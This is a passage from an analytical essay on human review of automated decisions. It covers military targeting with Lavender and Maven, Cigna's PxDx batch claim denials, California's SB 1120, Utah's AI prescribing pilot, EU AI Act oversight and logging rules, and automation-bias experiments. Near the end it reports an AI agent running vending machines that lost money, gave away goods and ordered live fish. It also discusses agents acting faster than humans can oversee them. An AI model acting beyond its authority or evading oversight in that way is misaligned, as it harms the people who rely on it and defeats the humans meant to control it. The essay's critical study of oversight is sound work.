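The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it had no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF (2024) set out its procedure in a longer statement, last updated in October 2026. An analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander's decision must rest on a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike, and nobody may identify a target from Lavender alone.

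The IDF and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people and whether the army fixed the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance. Their accounts of human review conflict less, because the IDF describes what its standing procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if reviews had become less thorough while the written procedure stayed the same.

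The IDF could support its version with the number of analysts, the time they spent on each target and the share of suggestions they rejected, but its statement includes none of this information. The evidence against that version is also limited, because the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer. Abraham says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, but readers cannot question those sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

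### Targeting in the Iran war

American commanders have given a similar assurance about their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but "the final decision is always made by a human". *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that his forces had by then carried out 5,500 strikes in 11 days.

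The main software was the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir technology. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear how far American forces relied on such tools. Senior officials have since said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The same article cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

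O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 of those strikes came in the first 24 hours. Spending an hour independently checking each one would have required about 84 analysts on 12-hour shifts, which is not many for the Pentagon. Planners had probably prepared a large share of the targets before the war, so the pace of the bombing does not show how long anyone spent checking them. Former officials nevertheless told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up, and critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing covered by Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

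On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Arms Control Association puts the dead at more than 170, most of them pupils. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed that the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

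A later Bloomberg investigation attributed more of the failure to AI. According to *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Bloomberg found that an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, adds staffing cuts and notes that the Pentagon has not released the review.

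These explanations are compatible. Old records can mislead both software and people, and the Pentagon had fewer staff whose job was to question those records. In 2025 it had closed a programme that called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

At Minab, reviewing the same file for longer would probably have achieved little, just as Colonel Klein gained little by asking one informant the same question seven times. Reasonable care required someone to compare recent images with old ones. A rule could require every target to have a recent image and a named person who has compared it with the old record, and compliance would be easy to audit.

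### PxDx

The evidence about Cigna is much firmer because it includes the company's own records. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to one of the company's doctors. The doctors signed off on refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

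According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a $350 blood test because of bone pain. The test confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, calling it "not medically necessary". On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would ordinarily require a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

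Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures in the company's records counted refusals.

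PxDx saved money partly because it made refusing cheap. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, with screening by a nurse and review by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that.

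Cigna would still have saved money with a short review. At an invented rate of $180 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time cost $15. Under Learned Hand's test, a five-minute review of a $350 claim is worthwhile if it prevents a wrongful refusal in more than about 4 per cent of cases. ProPublica does not report how many refusals were wrong, and Cigna could not have known either if nobody read the files.

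California's insurance regulations already set a standard of care independent of this calculation by requiring a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would comply. Some Cigna executives had thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", but a former official said the company's lawyers approved it. At a minimum, a reasonable insurer would have a doctor open the file before refusing to pay for something the patient's own doctor had ordered.

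Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. On 300,000 refusals, that would leave 285,000 that nobody looked at again.

### Reviewers, hours and cases

The average time available for a review is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of cases. A duty of careful review does not increase that time unless the employer hires more reviewers or sends them fewer cases. The table applies this formula to Cigna's 300,000 refusals, assuming that a full-time doctor can spend 320 hours reviewing in two months.

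| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than a third of one |
| 20 seconds | 1,667 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

If Cigna had assigned ten doctors to the work full time, then however conscientious they were, they would have had 38 seconds for each claim. A court that found 38 seconds careless would be criticising a staffing decision made before the doctors opened a file. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, accepted that proper reviews would mean hiring many more doctors, and called that inefficient.

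An auditor can use the same formula as a simple test. According to Cigna's records, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent 320 hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim on average. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken her over five years. The auditor can rule out a five-minute review from the number of refusals and the doctor's working hours, without a time stamp for each decision.

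Cigna had collected these figures for its own use, sending its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The scorecards became evidence of how little review took place only because reporters obtained them. After a reporter described the practice, Maryland's insurance regulator said it raised "some red flags". The practice could be audited, but it had existed in some form for more than a decade before the public learned of these numbers.

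No comparable record has emerged from the Israeli military. An army has good reasons to keep its target files secret, but it could tell a parliamentary committee or a military inspector how many targets each officer approved on each shift without identifying the targets.

An insurer that knew regulators would check its review times could also set its software to hold each file open for five minutes, and regulators could detect this only by measuring the reviewers' accuracy.

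Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that PxDx violates the state's requirement that reviews be thorough, fair and objective. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let other claims proceed. The judge was deciding whether the allegations were legally sufficient, not whether they were true.

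### California's SB 1120

California responded to the wider use of such software with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Software may still help, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and not rely solely on group data. The act covers reviews both before and after treatment.

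Doctors already signed the refusals at Cigna, so reserving the decision to a clinician would not by itself have changed much there. California law had also long allowed only qualified clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 is more useful where it requires the clinician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who approves 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file has not done this.

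The act therefore appears to prohibit PxDx as ProPublica described it, but a slightly slower version would be harder to judge. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it does not require a record of how long a clinician spends on a file. Suppose an insurer's software summarises the medical record in three lines and recommends a refusal, and a doctor reads the summary and agrees within 20 seconds. The insurer could argue that the doctor had considered everything the act lists, and a court would have to decide whether reading a summary counts as a review.

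The act lets regulators inspect the software, access they seem to have lacked with PxDx. They would learn more by also requesting each doctor's number of refusals and working hours. A legislature that wanted to prevent rapid approval could make insurers report both every quarter. It could also set a maximum caseload, although a single limit would be too low for simple claims and too high for complex ones, which take longer to review.

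An insurer might also avoid SB 1120, which applies to decisions about medical necessity, by classifying a refusal as a coding error. Cigna has said that it uses its technology to verify codes. If a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis counts as a coding error, the act does not require a clinician to be involved, although the patient receives the same bill. That argument would have been difficult to make in van Terheyden's case, because Cigna's letter used the words "medically necessary". The act also does little for people whose employers pay for their care directly, because federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance regulation.

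SB 1120 allows insurers to approve claims by software alone. This is sensible, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer a few hundred dollars, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient with the bill or without the treatment. It also gives clinicians more time to review refusals.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried to avoid the workload problem by reducing human review in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

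The physician thus starts by approving decisions and later supervises, seeing them only after they have taken effect. At five minutes each, the first 100 approvals take a little over eight hours and the next 400 reviews take about 33. A weekly sample of 20 would take 100 minutes whether Nolla had a thousand patients or 300,000, so the physician would never have to rush through files to keep up.

The early stages also provide evidence of how often the AI makes errors. If the physician would notice any error and finds none in the first 100 cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent. The weekly sample of 20 cases is less sensitive. If a software update raised the error rate to 5 per cent, the sample would include at least one error 64 per cent of the time, so the problem might go unnoticed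 for a week or two.

On Abraham's account, the Israeli army also checked a few hundred cases and then relaxed its supervision. But it did so after finding that one selection in ten was wrong, and his sources mention no regular sampling afterwards to show whether a lower threshold had led to more errors. Its mistakes were also far more serious. A physician who finds on Friday that a patient was given the wrong acne cream can still tell the patient to stop using it. Reviewing a sample of bombings might improve the next week's targets, but it could not help the people already killed.

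Reasonable care would require Nolla and its physician to act on what they find. If several prescriptions in one week's sample were wrong, a careful operator would go back to approving each one beforehand until it found the cause. Utah could make that response compulsory by setting an error rate at which prior approval resumes, in addition to the patient numbers Becker's uses to describe the stages. An inspector could then check compliance against the physician's weekly results.

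## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

California's SB 1120 governs only the refusal of medical care and names the professionals who must make that decision. The European Union's AI Act applies the same few paragraphs on human oversight to hiring software, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and AI inside medical devices, all of which it classes as "high-risk". It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

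Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company is the provider, so Article 14 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires it to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build safeguards into the program, identify safeguards for the supermarket chain to put in place, or both.

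The supermarket's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights, the supermarket must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article places a duty on the recruiter who reads the scores. If the recruiter accepts every score without thinking, a regulator has to show that one of the two companies prepared the recruiter badly. It is sensible to focus on the companies, since Uber and Cigna decided how many people did the checking and how much time they had.

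The provider's instructions link its duties to the deployer's. A software company that wrote "allow five minutes for each application" would be setting a minimum time for all its customers, although a customer might object that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. But a provider has little reason to write such an instruction, because a rival product with less demanding instructions would be cheaper to run.

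### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the deployer's overseers to do. The table applies the list to the hiring program.

| The overseer must be able to | What an inspector can examine in the product | What depends on the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies | Documentation of error rates, and warnings about unusual applications | Reading the documentation and noticing when scores look odd |
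| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training material, and whether the screen shows the score before the application | Doubting a score that seems plausible |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Whether the screen explains what a score of 70 means | Not mistaking a ranking for a probability |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether an override works and changes the result | Being willing to disagree |
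| (e) Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Whether the button works, and how quickly | Recognising when to press it |

The stop button comes closest to a pure control requirement, because a tester can press it repeatedly and record what happens. Even so, the provider has to work out what a "safe state" is. A hiring program can simply stop, while a program that balances an electricity grid has to hand over control first.

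An inspector can test an override in the software nearly as easily, but a working button is of little use if the recruiter has to write a page of reasons to disagree with a score and none to agree with it. The inspector could measure this difference by timing how long each takes. The remedy might lie with either company, since the provider designs the form and the supermarket decides how managers treat recruiters who often disagree.

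The item on automation bias is the hardest to enforce, because it concerns awareness. A recruiter can pass a quiz on automation bias and still follow a wrong score. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and so not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context. The software company cannot know, for example, that the supermarket has given one recruiter 400 applications to finish by Friday.

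*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, describes Article 14 as requiring a capability that a regulator cannot observe in the system's output. If a supermarket's recruiter accepts a hundred of the system's scores for job applicants, the output looks the same whether the recruiter considered every score or none. An inspector can see that the supermarket appointed and trained someone to oversee the system, but this is weak evidence that the person could have stopped a bad decision.

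The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider of a simple tool can therefore argue that its users need less explanation or a more basic way to intervene, and the article sets no threshold for deciding whether the provider is right.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act's most precise control requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database of photographs. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A programmer can make the software withhold the result until two people have confirmed it, and the required number stays the same however busy the staff are.

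A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, eases the two-person requirement. According to the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may include the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. A deployer that already has an operator may therefore need only one more person.

How much that second person helps depends on whether the two verify matches "separately". Suppose a system wrongly flags ten people in a day, and each verifier mistakenly confirms one false match in five. One verifier would let two false matches through. Two verifiers whose mistakes were independent would let through 0.4 a day on average. If the second verifier repeated half of the first one's mistakes, they would let through one a day. The verifiers are likely to share some mistakes even if neither sees the other's answer, because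 the software flags faces that resemble the wanted person, and those faces are also the most likely to fool people.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the most important uses of the technology, and a mistaken match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 14 does not set a test for when a legislature may consider the requirement disproportionate.

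Article 26 adds controls when investigators use recorded material to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. Beforehand or within 48 hours, they must obtain authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority subject to judicial review. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They do not need authorisation for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect if the attempt rests on objective, verifiable facts directly related to the crime.

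A judge who authorises such a search usually does so before anyone knows whom the software will pick out, so judicial approval is a poor substitute for a second person who compares the faces. Article 26 requires the police to document each use and report on their use every year. It also bars them from relying solely on the software's output for a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position, but it does not specify how strong the additional basis must be.

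### What an auditor can learn from the logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help the provider follow the system after sale and the deployer monitor it. These purposes all concern the system's behaviour more than its overseer's.

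Article 12 requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these logs to confirm that two people verified every match, and could also notice if the same pair had confirmed 480 matches in a two-hour session. The pair would have had an average of 15 seconds per match if they did all the checking while the system was running.

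The same log would not show whether either person compared the faces carefully. The minimum contents cover only inputs that led to a match, so they would not show how often the system missed someone it should have found. Article 12 lists no minimum contents for the hiring program. Its log might contain every score and the time the program produced it, but not whether the recruiter opened the application.

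*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted platform Futurium, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override took place, but it may be unable to show what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether intervention was still possible then. Without those details, an auditor cannot tell a well-founded override from a lucky guess.

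Some of the missing evidence has to come from the deployer's own records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against relying on an organisational chart to prove oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should trigger an intervention, how to escalate a problem and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records would help an auditor reconstruct an incident, but a company could keep them even if its reviewer never had time to intervene.

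Deployers must retain the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum can expire before a dispute is resolved. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna over Nick van Terheyden's blood test seven months after the test, when a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted the record. A rejected job applicant may take even longer to suspect that software was involved, although Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

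### The technical standard and the meaning of "effective"

Article 14 can be criticised because "effective" oversight is an open standard, much like "reasonable care". The Act relies on technical standards to supply the detail, so the law can remain general while engineers work from a more specific document. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

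The European standard on human oversight is late. In December 2025 AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to help companies in the meantime. The guideline referred to a single European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the European standards bodies have since split into parts. The part on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. The part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in Germany in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by 7 October.

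A draft under consultation does not give a company the legal presumption. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the Act appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, but that standard covers quality management, not human oversight.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft may skip the usual formal vote if the consultation result is positive. They would then deal with comments in the next version. If a critic pointed out a weak test of human oversight, the correction might therefore not appear until companies had begun to rely on the first version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. Without it, companies might have no standard when the duties begin.

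The public also has trouble following the work. The German edition of the oversight draft costs at least €105.20. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to improve the transparency of the organisations that write the standards. Transparency matters more in standards for oversight than in standards for, say, a file format, because deciding how much checking is enough partly means deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants to tolerate.

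A finished standard would address only part of the objection. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector and intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. Such a standard can specify what a screen must display or how an override must work, but it is unlikely to limit how many applications a supermarket may give one recruiter.

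Someone also has to test whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple but weak checklists and empirical tests that take far more resources. Suppose a regulator required overseers to catch at least 80 per cent of the program's errors (the Act does not contain this figure). In a test with 50 errors, they would have to catch at least 45 to show with 95 per cent confidence that they met the threshold. If the program made one error in 20, collecting 50 errors from ordinary work would mean rechecking about 1,000 applications. Inserting known errors takes less work, but each new version of the program might require another round of testing.

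Leaving "effective" open also has an advantage, because no fixed review time would suit every system the Act covers. Product tests can make Article 14 reasonably operationalizable for providers. For deployers, "necessary" competence and support will remain close to a care standard unless the Commission's guidelines on Article 26 are much more specific than the article itself.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

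European law addressed human involvement before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person gives explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

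Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as calling for a supervisor, but they observe that many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR to require an approver. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. A bank whose employee clicks "confirm" after the computer rejects a loan can argue that Article 22 does not apply because the decision was not solely automated.

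In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited when a company can argue that it only supplies a score and that someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had made that argument about a score it calculated for a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

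The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender to explain it, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know but could say that it had made no decision. The AI Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer in a similar way, and a job applicant could face the same difficulty with hiring software.

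The judgment shifted attention from whether a person was present to how much that person relied on the machine. This is a better test of human involvement but harder to apply. The court did not quantify "strongly", and a high rate of agreement can have different causes. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may have reached the same view by examining the files. The bank could find out by giving some staff the files without the scores and comparing the results.

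The Commission has taken a similar view of nominal reviewers under the AI Act. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. A company therefore gains little under either law from a reviewer who can be shown to lack real power.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, alongside its changes to the AI Act. Negotiators had not agreed on the GDPR amendments by August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

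### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The changes to the AI Act moved faster. The Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later. It postponed the main high-risk duties, including Articles 12, 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, credit and policing. For AI covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

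The regulation's preamble cites the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the new dates. These are good reasons, since providers could hardly design for a standard that did not exist, and some countries would have had no authority ready to check compliance. The new dates are fixed, so unless legislators amend the Act again, the duties will apply even if the oversight standard is unfinished.

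A rule for existing systems extends the effect of the delay. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The software company could launch its hiring program in November 2027 and sell it for years without building in the oversight that Article 14 requires. A supermarket that bought it would also be exempt from Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

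This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which would be awkward for an AI product that needs regular improvement. Much will depend on what authorities regard as a significant change. Replacing the underlying model seems to qualify, but a new layout for the override button probably would not.

The amendment narrowed where Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply without changing their wording. It removed AI in machinery from their direct application and required the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to other products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Oversight will not weaken if the replacement rules are as strict as promised, but checking this will require comparing several laws.

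The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applied, became weaker. It had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level for any individual. Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, but until December 2027 the Act only requires a company whose recruiters use the hiring program to prepare them under the weaker literacy duty.

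### Compensation when oversight fails

The AI Act allows authorities to act against a company, but it does not give an injured person a claim for damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for that purpose in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. For a provider, one such fault was failing to design the system for effective human oversight.

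In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the missing review made a difference, but the proposed directive would have required the company to prove that it did not. The Commission dropped the directive from its work programme on 11 February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that no successor is planned.

The new Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect or a causal link, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

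If an AI system in a medical device gives a wrong dose, and the nurse can see the error but has no means of stopping it, the patient could claim that the missing control made the device defective. The directive lets courts presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of Article 14 could decide the issue. But Article 14 will not apply to such devices until August 2028. Until then, the patient would have to rely on other safety rules or on what the public is entitled to expect.

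The directive offers the rejected job applicant much less. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost salary or discrimination on their own. It is also aimed at manufacturers and other suppliers of the product. If the device had a working stop button but the hospital assigned a nurse who was not trained to use it, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The European rules on compensation therefore cover the design of oversight better than its daily practice.

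### Article 14 and AI agents

Another objection is that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that people may not have over AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's oversight provisions are ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. They also say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks, and that the companies involved have distinct roles.

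The main example is an agent that Anthropic set up to run office vending machines. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to this agent because running vending machines is not a high-risk use. The Act's duties depend mainly on a system's purpose, but an agent with a harmless purpose can still have access to money and email.

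An agent that recruits staff would be high-risk. Suppose it searches for candidates, writes to them, arranges interviews and rejects those who seem unsuitable, taking 2,000 actions a day. A recruiter who checked every action in an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds for each. The override in Article 14(4) is also less useful here than for a system that produces a single score, because the recruiter sees a shortlist that omits the people the agent has passed over. The stop button would prevent further rejections but would not recall letters already sent.

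Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work when an agent acts too fast and at too large a scale for a person to react to each event. They describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency on its own. People can adjust the thresholds for emergency braking beforehand. The supermarket could similarly let its agent search freely, cap the number of people it may contact, and require a recruiter to approve every rejection.

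Article 14 allows such an arrangement, because the provider must match oversight to the system's risks and autonomy. But unlike the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons, it doesn't list limits on time, scale or type of action. A provider could offer a dashboard and a stop button and claim to have covered the five abilities. A regulator would then have to argue that this oversight was not effective for an agent that acts every few seconds.

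If nobody can oversee an agent effectively, the provider may not sell it for high-risk purposes once the duties apply. The difficulty of control is then a reason to restrict the agent, not evidence that the legal requirement is mistaken. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more troubling problem with the assumption that roles are distinct. The maker of a general-purpose agent can state that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. If the supermarket uses it for hiring anyway, the supermarket becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the duty to design for oversight. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and give technical access to such a company, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out the change. The supermarket would then be responsible for building human oversight into an agent whose workings it may have no right to examine.

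## Tests of whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a trained person who can override a system will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing people a mixture of right and wrong AI advice and counting the errors they failed to catch. Many of these experiments were done in medicine, where a later operation or a panel of specialists can establish the right answer.

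### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* takes its figure of 45.5 per cent for automation bias from an experiment on diagnosing torn knee ligaments. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomly chose who would start with the AI and left 14 days between the rounds. They counted automation bias whenever a clinician was right without the AI but wrong when shown an incorrect AI diagnosis.

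That happened 132 times in 8,000 readings and accounted for 45.5 per cent of the 290 errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. But the AI also corrected 833 mistakes. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, above the AI's own accuracy of about 91 per cent.

The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in 67 per cent of those, so the 45.5 per cent is not the share of AI errors they accepted. Without the AI, they had been right in 77 per cent of the same readings, so the bad advice lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

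Even the count of 132 may be too high, because clinicians are not perfectly consistent. In about 60 readings, a clinician who had been wrong without advice gave the right answer after seeing wrong advice. The advice can hardly explain those changes, so some of the changes for the worse were probably due to chance too.

Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system when its stated confidence was low. Wrong advice with low confidence still misled them, though they denied it in interviews afterwards. A reviewer's signed statement that they remained alert to automation bias is therefore poor evidence that they did.

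Clinicians without training in sports medicine were the most easily swayed, but they gained the most, improving from 79 to 95.5 per cent. The results might differ in a hospital, where doctors examine the patient and are responsible for the diagnosis. In the test they looked for only one injury, and with the AI they took about nine seconds per scan.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

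| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop looks far larger than in the knee study, partly because the baselines differ. The knee study compared clinicians who saw wrong advice with the same clinicians working alone. The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the drop also includes the help that right advice gave.

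The AI's suggestions may also have been harder to check, because the radiologists had to rate each image on a scale of suspicion, where a suggestion slightly too high or too low can seem reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is hard to verify independently.

A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. With a more accurate product, its radiologists would see fewer errors than the volunteers did and have less reason to be suspicious, so they might miss an even larger share of the errors. But they would also have real patients to worry about, which might make them more careful.

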